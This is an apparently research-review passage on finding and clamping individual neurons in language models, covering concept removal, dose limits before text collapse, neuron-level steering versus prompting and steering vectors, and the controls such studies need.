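The search for concept neurons grew out of *Targeted Angular Reversal of Weights (TARS) for Knowledge Removal* (2024), in which Davies, Iacovides and Mandic removed concepts from Llama 3.1 8B by editing a handful of weight vectors. To remove Sherlock Holmes, they gave the model a long description of the detective and took the residual stream vector at the end of it. They made about 11 million copies of this vector with random noise added, kept the copies for which the unembedding matrix gave "Sherlock" a probability of at least 95%, and averaged them to get a vector for the concept. They then compared it with all 917,504 gate and input vectors in the model and replaced the most similar ones with the reverse of this concept vector.

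One edit reduced the probability of "Sherlock" after the description from 41% to zero. (The description mentions the television series "Sherlock", so the model could partly copy the answer.) "Saturn" took four edits and "Voldemort" three. For "dog", one edit based on an English description also removed "chien" and "Hund" as answers to the French and German translations. Removing five concepts barely changed the model's predictions on general Wikipedia text, with a median KL divergence of 0.0015. The median was 0.09 on the Wikipedia page about dogs and 0.89 on the page about Sherlock Holmes.

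These results show that changing one vector in 917,504 can block a word. They don't show that the model kept its knowledge of Sherlock Holmes in the original vector, because the edit replaces that vector with one that points against the concept. If this is an input vector, the neuron's input reading becomes strongly negative whenever the concept comes up, and the neuron may then do something it never did before. Putting the same reversed vector into a randomly chosen neuron would show how much the choice of neuron matters, but Davies and colleagues do not report such a test.

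TARS needs a description and a new vector for every concept. Davies's 2025 method needs neither, because it decodes the weights directly.

### Scoring 458,752 neurons

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in total. Davies multiplied every neuron's input vector, a row of the up-projection matrix, by the unembedding matrix and applied the softmax, which gives each neuron a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This took just under 15 minutes for the whole model in the first version of the paper, from January 2025, and less than 10 seconds in the revised version from February, retitled *Flash Interpretability*. Storage is a bigger obstacle than computation. A full table for the 128,256-token vocabulary would hold 58.8 billion numbers, or about 118 gigabytes at two bytes each, so it makes sense to keep only the top tokens for each neuron.

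To find the neuron for a given word, Davies scores each neuron by how far the word stands out from the rest of the neuron's list:

score = probability of the target token / average probability of the neuron's top 100 tokens

The paper defines the denominator as an average in one place and a sum in another. Both give the same top-scoring neuron, since the sum is always 100 times the average. The softmax total also cancels, so only the gaps between the tokens' raw scores matter. Using the average, a neuron scores 6.9 if "dog" has a raw score of 5 and the other 99 top tokens have 3, and it scores 1 if all 100 tokens tie.

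This rule favours neurons that single out one token, which isn't quite the same as singling out one concept. Suppose 19 other dog words, such as "dogs" and "puppy", also had a raw score of 5. The neuron would then be a better candidate for a dog neuron, but its score would fall from 6.9 to 3.2.

The score also depends on the length of the input vector. Halving the vector halves all the raw scores, which lowers a score of 6.9 to 2.7. In a gated neuron, you can halve the input vector and double the output vector without changing what the model does. So part of the ranking is arbitrary unless you first scale all the input vectors to the same length.

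The sign symmetry of gated neurons causes a similar problem, because a dog neuron may have "dog" at the bottom of its input list, where a search for high probabilities misses it. Searching both ends of every list would fix this with almost no extra computation.

### The sweeps from −500 to 500

The search identified neuron 1,442 in layer 26 for "dog" and neuron 313 in layer 32 for "California". Davies clamped each neuron at values from −500 to 500 and recorded the probability that the word would come next. After "My favourite animal is", the probability of "dog" rose from about 0 at the most negative clamp values to above 0.9 at the most positive. The probability of "California" approached 1 at strongly negative values.

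A rise to 0.9 is a large effect. If the model gave "dog" a 5% chance without clamping, the clamp would have to add about 5.1 to its logit relative to all other tokens, multiplying its odds by 171. But the clamp values are also large. The "review" neuron in OLMo-7B never exceeded 14, and although activations aren't directly comparable between models, 500 is probably far outside the range the "dog" neuron reaches without clamping.

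Davies then clamped the "dog" neuron at 145 in the instruct version of the model and asked about its favourite animal. The answers were always about dogs. The neuron therefore kept its effect through instruction tuning, which is consistent with about three quarters of the input vectors keeping their top token. But the question makes the test easier, because it already asks for an animal and "dog" is a common answer.

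Davies's other cases involve Sherlock Holmes and, through the word "wizard", Dumbledore. This kind of search can only target words associated with a character, and "wizard" fits Merlin as well as Dumbledore.

### Reading one vector and writing another

Davies's search uses only a neuron's input vector, while clamping acts through its output vector. The two vectors may not match the same word, as with the "YouTube" neuron in OLMo-7B.

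The clamp's effect also depends on where in the neuron it is applied. The activation is Swish(gate reading) × input reading. An experimenter could fix the input reading and let the gate vary with the text, or fix the whole activation. Davies does not say which, and the paper links no code. If the clamp fixes the input reading at 145, a gate reading of 2 gives an activation of 255, while a gate reading of −10 gives an activation close to zero. The size of the clamp's effect, and sometimes its sign, would then change from one token to the next.

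The simplest explanation for the "dog" neuron is that its output vector also promotes "dog", either directly or through the six later layers. This is an inference from the sweep, but it would be unsurprising, since most neurons that write a direction they also read are enrichment neurons of some kind.

The reversed sign of the "California" neuron is more puzzling. Layer 32 is the last layer, so no later layer can have reversed the effect, and the reversal must come from the neuron itself. Two explanations seem likely. The output vector may point away from "California", so that a negative activation promotes the word. Or the output vector may point towards "California" while the gate reading is slightly negative, so that Swish reverses the sign of the clamp. The table shows what each explanation would require when the clamp is at −500.

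| What the clamp fixes | Gate reading | Activation | Where "California" must be in the output list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | any | −500 | at the bottom |
| Input reading | 2 | −881 | at the bottom |
| Input reading | −1 | +134 | at the top |
| Input reading | −5 | +17 | at the top |

The last row shows that even a mostly closed gate lets through a sizeable activation when the clamp is this large.

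*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) shows that when a steering vector becomes large enough, the logits stop depending on the prompt and approach the vocabulary projection of the normalised steering vector. For a neuron in the last layer, this means that a very strong clamp makes the model predict whatever is at one end of the neuron's output list. Since the probability of "California" approached 1 in the sweep, the word is probably at or very near one end of that list, though the sweep alone can't show which.

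The more likely explanation is that the neuron's output vector is opposed to its input vector. That would make the "California" neuron a depletion neuron, and Gerstner and Schütze found a tendency towards depletion in the last layers of all their models, including Llama 3.1 8B. This explanation also holds wherever Davies applied the clamp, whereas a negative gate would explain the result only if Davies clamped the input reading.

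Projecting the neuron's output vector onto the vocabulary would show whether the output vector or the gate is responsible. If "California" ranks at the bottom, the cause is the output vector; if it ranks at the top, the cause must be the gate, and recording the gate's value on the prompt would confirm this. The projection takes about half a billion multiplications, and the weights are public. Repeating the sweep on several prompts would also help, because the gate might be negative on one prompt and positive on another, which would reverse the clamp's effect.

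The same model family contains a neuron that clearly works through negative activations. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which adds "John" when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, or the author of the fourth Gospel. The gate is open only when the activation is negative, so the neuron always adds the negative of its output vector. An automated description based on the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention John.

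### What random neurons do

Davies shows that clamping these neurons can change the model's output in the predicted way, apart from the sign. Davies doesn't clamp random neurons for comparison, measure whether the text stays fluent, or test models other than the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The most important omission is a success rate over a large set of words, because the search returns a best neuron for any word, including words that have no good neuron.

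Random neurons matter because pushing almost any neuron hard can have surprising effects. The *Neuron Persona Library*, a website, records how Qwen3-8B answered when asked who it was, with each of its 442,368 neurons pushed up and then down. Normally the model answers that it is Qwen, a language model developed by Alibaba Cloud. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about one in 26, it claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. With neuron 271 of layer 7 pushed up, for example, it answered that it was a smallpox virus. Another 35,074 replies were off topic. A language model sorted the replies, and no human has checked its labels. In a rerun of 580 clear cases under slightly different computing conditions, the result held in 536.

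A strange reply is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has a particular meaning. Davies's results are better evidence, because Davies chose the word before clamping the neuron, and a random neuron would rarely promote "dog". But two or three successful examples can't show how often the method works.

*Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) studies Qwen3.5-4B and includes the missing control. Chawla and Dhiman wanted a neuron that makes a fictional texting partner guarded or warm. They wrote a guarded and an eager reply to each of eight messages, ran all 16 replies through the model, and looked for the neurons whose activations differed most between the two kinds. This led them to neuron 7515 in layer 9. They never projected its weights onto the vocabulary.

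To compare neurons fairly, they scaled each push by the length of the neuron's output vector:

added activation = dose × typical length of the stream / length of the output vector

A dose of 0.3 adds a vector 30% as long as the typical residual stream vector, whichever neuron is used. Davies's clamp values aren't scaled to the residual stream, so a value of 145 adds a vector twice as long for a neuron whose output vector is twice as long.

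Three language models rated the replies from 1 (fully engaged) to 5 (holding back) without being told which neuron had been clamped. Each average covers 27 replies.

| Condition | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.17 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Three random neurons, dose 0.3 | 1.50–1.83 | 1.29–2.00 | 1.17–1.71 |
| Neuron 7515, dose 0.3 | 2.92 | 2.96 | 2.58 |

Clamping the random neurons also made the replies more distant. For rater B, the most effective random neuron produced almost half the rise that neuron 7515 did. Without the random neurons for comparison, the whole rise would have looked specific to neuron 7515.

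Chawla and Dhiman also switched the direction of the push between messages. Over 24 planned switches, the three raters saw the tone move in the intended direction 18 to 21 times for neuron 7515 and 7 to 9 times for a random neuron. A human reviewer judged many pairs of replies to be about the same, but found the steered reply more distant than the random-neuron reply whenever the two differed noticeably. The researchers chose the neuron and the dose through exploratory trials, so the result still needs to be tested on other characters and models.

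Before finding this neuron, they tried four neurons from an online catalogue of single-neuron effects. One labelled "Partner" inserted the word "partner" without making the character behave like one, and one labelled "Sleepy" made the model mention sleep. The other two made it echo the prompt, break character or produce incoherent text. None produced the guarded but warm style they wanted. It seems easier to get a model to use a word than to act on the idea, and a rise in the probability of "dog" measures only how likely the model is to use the word.

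### The " an" neuron in GPT-2

In an earlier study, *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, Miller and Neo (2023) measured what a neuron does at its normal strength. They studied how GPT-2 Large chooses between "a" and "an" before it has produced the word that follows, and found that the choice depends heavily on neuron 892 in layer 31.

In their main prompt, someone picks a pear from a pear tree and then climbs an apple tree. GPT-2 Large gives " an" a probability of 64% as the next token. (The space is part of the token.) When they changed the apple tree to a lemon tree, the model gave " a" a higher probability than " an". They then ran the lemon version again, but set one neuron to the activation it had in the apple version, a technique called activation patching. Unlike in Davies's clamping, the value comes from the model's own run on a similar text, so it isn't extreme.

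Patching neuron 892 alone restored 50% of the original difference between the logits of " an" and " a". Patching the whole layer restored 49%, so the other neurons in the layer did not help on balance.

To check that this held beyond one prompt, Miller and Neo ran about 10 million tokens of varied text through the model. The higher the neuron's activation, the more often " an" was the top prediction, and above an activation of about 10 it almost always was. But the neuron doesn't catch every case. The text contained " an" about 12,000 times, and the model ranked it first only about 1,500 times.

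They looked at the weights only after this. The output vector has a higher dot product with " an" than with any other token, and no other neuron has a higher dot product with " an". Here the projection agrees with the patching and the activations. The input vector is also close to " an", so the neuron seems partly to strengthen a prediction that earlier layers have begun to make.

They also searched for more neurons using the weights alone, much as Davies later did, but with output vectors. For each token, they found the neuron with the highest dot product and measured its lead over the second-highest. This search found a neuron for " though", which also predicted " however". On the larger text, its activation predicted " though" much less well than neuron 892's activation predicted " an".

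A stricter search, which required the neuron and the token to be each other's best match by a wide margin, worked better. For the five pairs that met this condition most clearly, the neuron's activation was strongly correlated with the model's predicting the token. The best pair was neuron 4142 of layer 33 and the token "i". Davies's score measures whether the word stands out in the neuron's list, but not whether the neuron stands out among all the neurons that rank the word highly. If several neurons match the word almost equally well, clamping one is less likely to show how the model normally produces the word.

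Still, these five pairs come from the top of a very long ranking, and most are probably about spelling or grammar rather than concepts. "An" is an especially easy case because the neuron's function involves nearly only one token.

### The "say a capital" neuron

A neuron can have a clear function that no single word describes. Arora and colleagues found one in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct while studying questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They used gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the answer, and kept 257 neurons for this question. They chose 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

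Changing the activations of a whole group altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups, all except the one for the general idea of a state. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state.

They then steered a single neuron from the "say a capital" group on 50 questions of this type, multiplying its activation by factors from 0 to 2. It is neuron 8079 in layer 23, written L23/N8079−, where the minus sign refers to its negative activations. Steering it alone changed the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", in more than half of the questions.

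Multiplying the existing activation avoids some of the problems with Davies's clamp. The sign stays the same, so the experimenter doesn't need to know in advance which end of the output list the neuron promotes. The strength stays within twice its normal value. Setting the factor to 0 also tests whether the model depends on the neuron, whereas a large clamp tests only whether the neuron can make the model produce a word. But scaling does nothing when the activation is zero, so it can't introduce a new topic.

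Davies's search would have trouble finding this neuron from the answers it helps to produce, because they vary by question, from "Austin" to other cities. A search for "capital" might work, but only if that word stands out in the input vector's list. The study covers only one type of question, and the researchers chose the neuron because it already had the highest estimated contribution in its group. Still, the study shows that one neuron can account for much of a reasoning step at close to normal strength.

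Neurons with a clear main function may also have rarer ones that a few prompts would not reveal. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Colorado" neuron with an occasional tornado mode. A sweep on a prompt about places would not distinguish it from a neuron that is only about Colorado.

### Golden Gate Claude

The best-known example of clamping, which Davies also cites, used an SAE feature rather than a neuron. In May 2024, Anthropic briefly released a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with the feature clamped at ten times its highest normal activation. Its replies to almost any question mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, and when asked about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge.

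Golden Gate Claude is a different kind of evidence, because an SAE feature's direction can combine what many neurons write. The feature also has no gate, and its activation is never negative, so raising it always pushes the residual stream in the same direction. Golden Gate Claude shows that a single well-chosen direction can dominate a model's conversation, but not that such a direction usually matches one neuron's output vector.

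More recent work suggests that individual neurons can often steer a model well if researchers select them by their outputs as well as by what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) selected neurons using the texts that activate them, automated descriptions, and J-lens readings of their output vectors. These neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods did. Davies's search uses none of this information, but adding the output list would take only a few more seconds and would let researchers predict the sign of the effect before clamping the neuron.

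## Dose, side effects and the number of neurons needed

A clamp that works on one prompt may fail on others, or damage the rest of the model's output. Studies that cover many prompts, neurons or concepts give a better idea of how strong an intervention should be, how many neurons it takes to change a model's behaviour, and whether intervening works better than asking the model for what you want.

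### Reducing toxicity in GPT-2

In an early test of this kind, the 2022 study by Geva and colleagues that introduced word lists for output vectors also tried to make GPT-2 produce fewer insults and threats. The researchers switched on neurons that promote harmless words instead of switching off neurons that promote toxic ones, because they had found that feed-forward layers change predictions mostly by promoting tokens. When a token rose to the top of the ranking, a few neurons had usually pushed it strongly, but the neurons' average effect on a token that lost the top place was close to zero, so other tokens had overtaken it.

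They searched the top 30 tokens of the output vectors for words such as "safe" and "peace", and picked ten neurons with coherent lists. This took less than five minutes, and they did not refine the selection afterwards. One neuron's top tokens were mostly forms of "thank", and another's included "peaceful", "stable" and "calm". Some lists were less clear, such as one topped by "free", "fit" and "legal". All ten were in layers 14 to 23 of a 24-layer GPT-2, where word lists are fairly reliable.

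The researchers set each neuron's activation to 3, which they considered relatively high. GPT-2 has no gates, so a positive activation always promotes the words at the top of the neuron's vocabulary projection. The model then continued 1,225 prompts that tend to produce extremely toxic text. The Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, rated each 20-token continuation, and a score above 0.5 counted as toxic.

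| Method | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 58.5% | 21.7 |
| Ten neurons picked by hand | 30.8% | 25.3 |
| Ten neurons picked automatically | 52.7% | 23.8 |
| Self-debiasing | 37.2% | 23.9 |
| Word filter | 46.9% | not reported |

Clamping the hand-picked neurons reduced toxic continuations by 47%, more than either of the two baselines, self-debiasing and a word filter. Self-debiasing finds the tokens that become more likely when the prompt encourages toxic text and lowers their probability. The word filter blocks a list of banned words.

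The automatic selection is the most informative comparison. Geva and colleagues scored each neuron's top 30 tokens for toxicity with the Perspective API and drew ten neurons at random from those that scored below 0.1. Pushing these neurons reduced toxicity by only 10%, so most of the effect seems to depend on a neuron's top tokens. But this was a single random draw, so it's a rough control.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. You can think of it as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Clamping the hand-picked neurons raised perplexity by a moderate 17%, but perplexity doesn't measure whether the continuations still made sense as replies to the prompts. Almost a third of the continuations were still toxic, and the researchers warned against using the method in practice without further work.

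### How far a clamp turns the residual stream

Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, measures each push relative to the length of the residual stream, as Chawla and Dhiman did with their texting partner, and works out when a push becomes too strong. Let t be the amount that the experimenter adds to the neuron's activation. The stream then gains t times the output vector. Liu compares t with a budget B:

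B = length of the residual stream vector / length of the output vector

g = t / B

At g = 1, the added vector is as long as the stream itself. An output vector is usually almost perpendicular to the stream, so the two form the short sides of a right triangle, and the new stream is the long side. The cosine between the new stream and the neuron's direction is then

cosine = g / √(1 + g²)

Later layers normalise the stream before reading it, which discards its length and keeps its direction. The cosine therefore measures how much of what they read comes from the neuron. By the same triangle, the new stream's cosine with its original direction is 1 / √(1 + g²), which measures how much of the original stream remains after normalisation.

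Suppose the stream has length 50 and the output vector has length 1, so that B is 50.

| Amount added (t) | Relative dose (g) | Cosine with the neuron's direction | Cosine with the original stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 73 | 1.46 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| 500 | 10 | 0.995 | 0.10 |

The first 15 units change the direction a lot and leave the original stream almost intact. Going from 73 to 500 mostly removes what remains of the original, and the model tends to repeat itself or produce nonsense. Davies's sweep for the "dog" neuron went up to 500, but without the lengths of the two vectors we can't say how many budgets that was.

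In six models, the cosines Liu measured matched the formula to two decimal places. The exceptions were a few neurons that were already strongly active before the intervention, so their cosine didn't start at zero. The match confirms the geometry, but we can't tell from it at what cosine the behaviour changes or the text breaks down.

### When the text breaks down

To find the dose at which text breaks down, Liu applied increasing doses to 24 random neurons in each model. Text counted as broken when too few of its pairs of neighbouring words were distinct, as happens when a model repeats a phrase. The collapse coefficient is the relative dose at which the text broke down, averaged over the neurons.

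| Model | Collapse coefficient | Cosine at collapse | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.37 | 0.81 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.43 | 0.82 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.65 | 0.86 | 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.62 | 0.85 | 7.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.46 | 0.83 | 25.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.79 | 0.87 | 184 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.38 | 0.81 | 5.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.31 | 0.30 | 1.1 |

In seven of the eight models, the text broke down when the added vector was about 1.4 to 1.8 times as long as the stream. For Llama-3.1-8B, this is the dose of 73 in the example above. The budget tends to grow with depth, so neurons in late layers can usually be clamped to larger values than those in early layers.

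These are averages, and individual neurons vary. In Llama-3.1-8B, the budget explained only 40% of the variation between neurons in the collapse dose. The criterion is also lenient, because text that is fluent but ignores the prompt doesn't count as broken. The coefficient is best treated as an upper limit for the dose.

Gemma-3-4B broke down at about a fifth of the relative dose of the other models. Liu attributes this to a single dimension that carries almost all of the length of its residual stream. The participation ratio measures roughly how many dimensions share the length, and Gemma's is 1.1. Under the usual definition, one dimension then has about 95% of the squared length. If the whole stream has length 50, all the other dimensions together have a length of about 11. A push of 0.31 budgets adds a vector of length 15.5, about 1.4 times the length of that remainder. If most of the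 useful information is in the remainder, Gemma is about as robust as the other models, and the budget overstates the effective size of its stream.

This explanation fits Gemma, but the participation ratio predicts robustness poorly in other models. Phi-3.5-mini has the second-lowest ratio and is about as robust as Qwen3-4B. Across the eight models, the correlation between the ratio and the collapse coefficient isn't statistically significant.

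More importantly for clamping, Gemma 2 and 3 also normalise the output of a feed-forward layer before adding it to the stream, which limits how much any neuron can add. However high Liu clamped a neuron's activation in Gemma, the cosine never exceeded 0.19 and the text stayed coherent. To reach the breaking point, Liu had to add the output vector directly to the stream, which in most other models has the same effect as clamping. A clamp that works in Llama may therefore do little in Gemma, even if the neuron has an equally clear word list.

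### From addition to multiplication

The dose also has to be large enough to change the behaviour. Liu's clearest example is neuron 13312 in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, which makes the model multiply instead of add, so it would answer "3 + 4 =" with 12. This behaviour is easy to score because each answer can be checked against the product.

The model kept adding at low doses, switched sharply to multiplication at a cosine of about 0.3, and began to produce broken output at about 0.75. The neuron therefore works between roughly 0.3 and 1.1 times the budget B. An experimenter who tried only a dose of 0.1 would conclude that the neuron has no effect, or that it destroys the output if the only dose tried were 3.

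The model still multiplied when the prompt contained worked examples of addition. Clamping ten random neurons, with doses matched to their budgets, never made it switch to multiplication, and it went on adding correctly. This control is stronger than those in most single-neuron studies, but with only ten neurons, the true rate of switching could still be as high as 28%.

Other behaviours need different doses. Neuron 347 in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B switches the model from English to Chinese at a cosine of about 0.32, even when the prompt asks for English only. A neuron in Qwen3.5-2B makes the model call every simple sum "mathematically impossible", but only once the cosine reaches about 0.6.

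The effects also differ in how long they last. When Liu stopped the push partway through a reply, a model pushed away from addition mostly returned to it, whereas a model pushed into Chinese usually continued in Chinese. The Chinese text already in the reply can explain this without the neuron, since the model also continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts when Liu supplied a Chinese opening without any push. For some behaviours, it may therefore be enough to clamp a neuron for the first few words, which would limit the side effects.

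Liu found candidates for these neurons by comparing activations on contrasting prompts, not by reading their word lists. The results therefore apply to dosing a neuron, however you found it.

Liu also tested whether the framework could predict which neurons would be controllable. Before intervening on each of fifteen neurons associated with safety-related behaviour in five models, Liu recorded a prediction of whether any dose would change the behaviour while the text stayed coherent. Eleven predictions were correct. Ten of the fifteen neurons were controllable, so predicting "controllable" every time would have given ten correct answers, and the one extra correct answer is almost no evidence that the predictions are useful.

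The predicted cosine at collapse did better, with an average error of 0.14, which fell to about 0.07 when the last fifth of the layers was excluded. Two of the wrong verdicts were for neurons in the final layers of Qwen models. These neurons had no effect at any coherent dose, and Liu suggests that too few layers remained to act on their output. The lengths of the vectors give a fair estimate of the maximum dose, but finding the minimum still requires a sweep. Liu tried to predict the minimum from the effects of small doses and failed.

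### How many neurons it takes

Many behaviours may depend on more than one neuron. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of neurons that makes a model perform a task. Their neurons are single entries in the outputs of attention heads, before the model maps those outputs into the residual stream, so their counts may not apply directly to feed-forward neurons.

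The twelve tasks include naming a country's capital, translating from English to French and picking the fruit from a list of words. A model usually infers such a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. Without examples, a word such as "France" doesn't show which task is meant, and the model rarely gives the right answer. The researchers tried to replace the examples with an intervention.

They first measured how much each neuron's average activation changes when the prompt includes ten examples. They then used gradients to estimate how much each change would raise the score of the correct answer, and kept the neurons with the largest estimates. Finally, they took up to 50 steps to adjust which neurons to push and how strongly to push each one, measuring the combined effect each time.

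The comparison is with function vectors, which average the outputs of the most important attention heads and add the result to the whole residual stream. The table shows accuracy on prompts without examples. The answer appears in the prompt for "extractive" tasks but not for "abstractive" ones.

| Model and tasks | No intervention | Function vector, best layer | 64 neurons | As many neurons as the stream has dimensions |
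|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, abstractive | 2% | 57% | 89% | 90% |
| Qwen3 8B, abstractive | 4% | 33% | 87% | 89% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, extractive | 28% | 63% | 98% | 99% |
| Qwen3 8B, extractive | 3% | 43% | 98% | 99% |

Across the tasks, 4 to 32 neurons were often enough to make the model perform the task. Going from 64 neurons to several thousand added only one or two percentage points. With fewer than 64, spreading the neurons across several layers helped considerably. With 64 or more, Ernst and colleagues could find a working set within one layer.

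Without the final adjustment, 64 neurons reached only 53% on the abstractive tasks in Qwen3 and 66% in Llama, even when they shared a strength tuned for the whole set. This is because the effects of single neurons don't simply add up. For English-to-French translation in Llama, the researchers sampled from the 16 neurons with the best estimates and pushed them one at a time, and some lowered the score of the correct answer. Pushing pairs of neurons worked best when the two strengths differed.

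Clamping more neurons also requires a smaller dose for each one. If k neurons in one layer have perpendicular output vectors and each gets a relative dose g, their combined relative dose is √k × g. Ten neurons at 0.3 each combine to about 0.95, which most models could tolerate. Sixty-four neurons at 0.3 each combine to 2.4, well past the breaking point of all the models Liu tested.

These results are encouraging for neuron-level steering, but the method needs labelled examples and gradients. The model can already do the tasks tested, and the score covers only the first token of the answer. A small set of neurons may be enough to select a skill that the model carries out elsewhere.

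### Side effects and activation ranges

In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) removed concepts from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B to measure the side effects of changing polysemantic neurons. They use "neuron" to mean a single entry of the residual stream after a layer, and they set many of these to zero at once. This is quite different from clamping one feed-forward neuron, but they also tested a possible remedy for the side effects.

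They first measured how much the most active 30% of these entries overlap between concepts. In GPT-2, positive and negative film reviews shared more than 60% of these top entries, compared with about 30% for two random selections. Some of this overlap may come from entries that are large for almost any text, rather than from entries that represent both concepts.

They also found that an entry's values for one concept tend to follow a bell curve, and that the curves for different concepts are often centred on different values. The remedy is to intervene only when the value is in the range typical of the target concept:

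range = mean ± 2.5 × standard deviation

For example, suppose an entry averages 2 on sports news and 4 on business news, with a standard deviation of 0.4 for both. The range for sports is 1 to 3, so the experimenter sets a value of 2.3 to zero but leaves a value of 4.1 unchanged. If business news averaged 2.5 instead, most of its values would also fall between 1 and 3 and be set to zero, so the remedy would hardly help.

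The researchers compared this with setting the same entries to zero for all inputs, using half of the entries in GPT-2 and 30% in Llama. The table shows the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, when the models classified news and encyclopedia articles by topic.

| Model and texts | Target concept, whole entry | Target concept, range only | Other concepts, whole entry | Other concepts, range only |
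|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, news | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, encyclopedia | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

With the range limited, the intervention removed the target concept almost as well and did less damage to the others. In GPT-2, which the researchers had fine-tuned for these tasks, most of the side effects disappeared. In Llama, accuracy on the other concepts still fell by half to two thirds. General language ability suffered much less. Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.0 to about 8 with the range limit, compared with 12 to 13 without it.

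Haider and colleagues got a better balance by dampening the values in the range instead of setting them to zero. They dampened each value by an amount that depended on its distance from the concept's average. The dampening raised perplexity by only 0.4 to 0.6.

For clamping, this remedy requires labelled text for every concept, which removes the main advantage of starting from the weights. It also works better for removing a concept than for steering towards a new topic. A "dog" neuron is in its typical range for dogs when the text is already about dogs, so an intervention limited to that range wouldn't bring dogs into a text about tax. You could instead leave the neuron alone only when its value is typical of another concept, but you would need to know what those other concepts are.

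### Training a model with more specific neurons

Another approach is to train a model so that its neurons overlap less. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, trained small models that keep only the 64 largest values of the hidden state and set the rest to zero, in all layers but the last two. Some sparse autoencoders do the same, but here the step is part of the language model itself. Each neuron is an entry of the hidden state and tends to respond to fewer tokens than a neuron in an ordinary model. One responded to words about work, and amplifying it made the model write about work.

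Takahashi and colleagues conclude that the constraint doesn't materially degrade performance, but their results are less favourable. The largest ordinary model had a perplexity of 9.3 on held-out text and answered 64% of questions correctly on an easy science test. The corresponding sparse model had a perplexity of 11.6 and answered 33% correctly, when guessing would give about 25%. On a test of choosing the most sensible continuation, the ordinary model scored 37% and the sparse model 28%. The two were close on some other tests, partly because the ordinary model was also near chance. Training can therefore produce neurons that are easier to steer, but it considerably reduced performance in these models.

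### Comparison with prompting, steering vectors and SAE features

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the most widely used comparison of steering methods. It covers 500 concepts in each of four layers, two in the instruct model Gemma-2-2B and two in the instruct model Gemma-2-9B. The model answers ordinary instructions while the experimenter tries to make it include an unrelated concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers.

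A judge model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which drops sharply when any rating is low. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score zero. A model that ignores the instruction and writes only about bridges therefore scores zero, however fluent it is. The sweeps for "dog" and "California" did not have this penalty.

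| Method | How it works | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | another model writes an instruction to include the concept | 0.89 |
| LoReFT | trains a small change to the hidden states | 0.74 |
| LoRA | trains a small change to the weights | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1 | trains one direction to both detect and add the concept | 0.54 |
| Difference in means | adds the average difference between texts with and without the concept | 0.24 |
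| SAE feature | adds the feature's decoder direction | 0.17 |

Prompting was the best method on average, and its advantage grew with model size. Its score rose from about 0.7 in the smaller model to 1.07 in the larger one, while the scores for SAE features stayed below 0.2. Instruct models learn to follow instructions, which favors prompting, so the comparison could look different for a base model.

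Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths and chose the best one for each concept. For every method, the model followed the instruction less well as the strength increased. The concept became more prominent with strength in the later layers, but in the earlier layers its prominence rose and then fell. Steering therefore starts to impair instruction following well below the strength at which text starts to repeat itself.

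They also tried choosing the SAE feature that best detected each concept in labelled text. Detection improved a lot, but the average steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. The best direction for detecting a concept isn't necessarily the best one to add, much as a neuron's input vector can be a poor predictor of its output vector's effect.

AxBench doesn't include single feed-forward neurons. The nearest neuron-level result is from Ernst and colleagues, who ran their method on one layer's concepts from each of the two models. With as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, it performed about as well as recent steering methods that change the whole stream. About 1,000 neurons were enough to reach that level, and 64 were enough to perform about as well as the weaker of these methods. Inserting an arbitrary concept into a long answer therefore seems to take many more neurons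 than selecting a familiar task.

Many of these neurons weren't specific to the concept. In the larger model, the researchers examined 150 concepts that they had successfully steered with 256 neurons each. They found 81 neurons that appeared in more than 80% of the sets, although the concepts ranged from grammar to personal struggles. These neurons may help the model express whatever concept the others determine. Concepts with similar meanings also tended to share neurons, so at least some of the rest seem to depend on the topic. Searching only for the neuron with the right word at the top of its list would miss the shared neurons.

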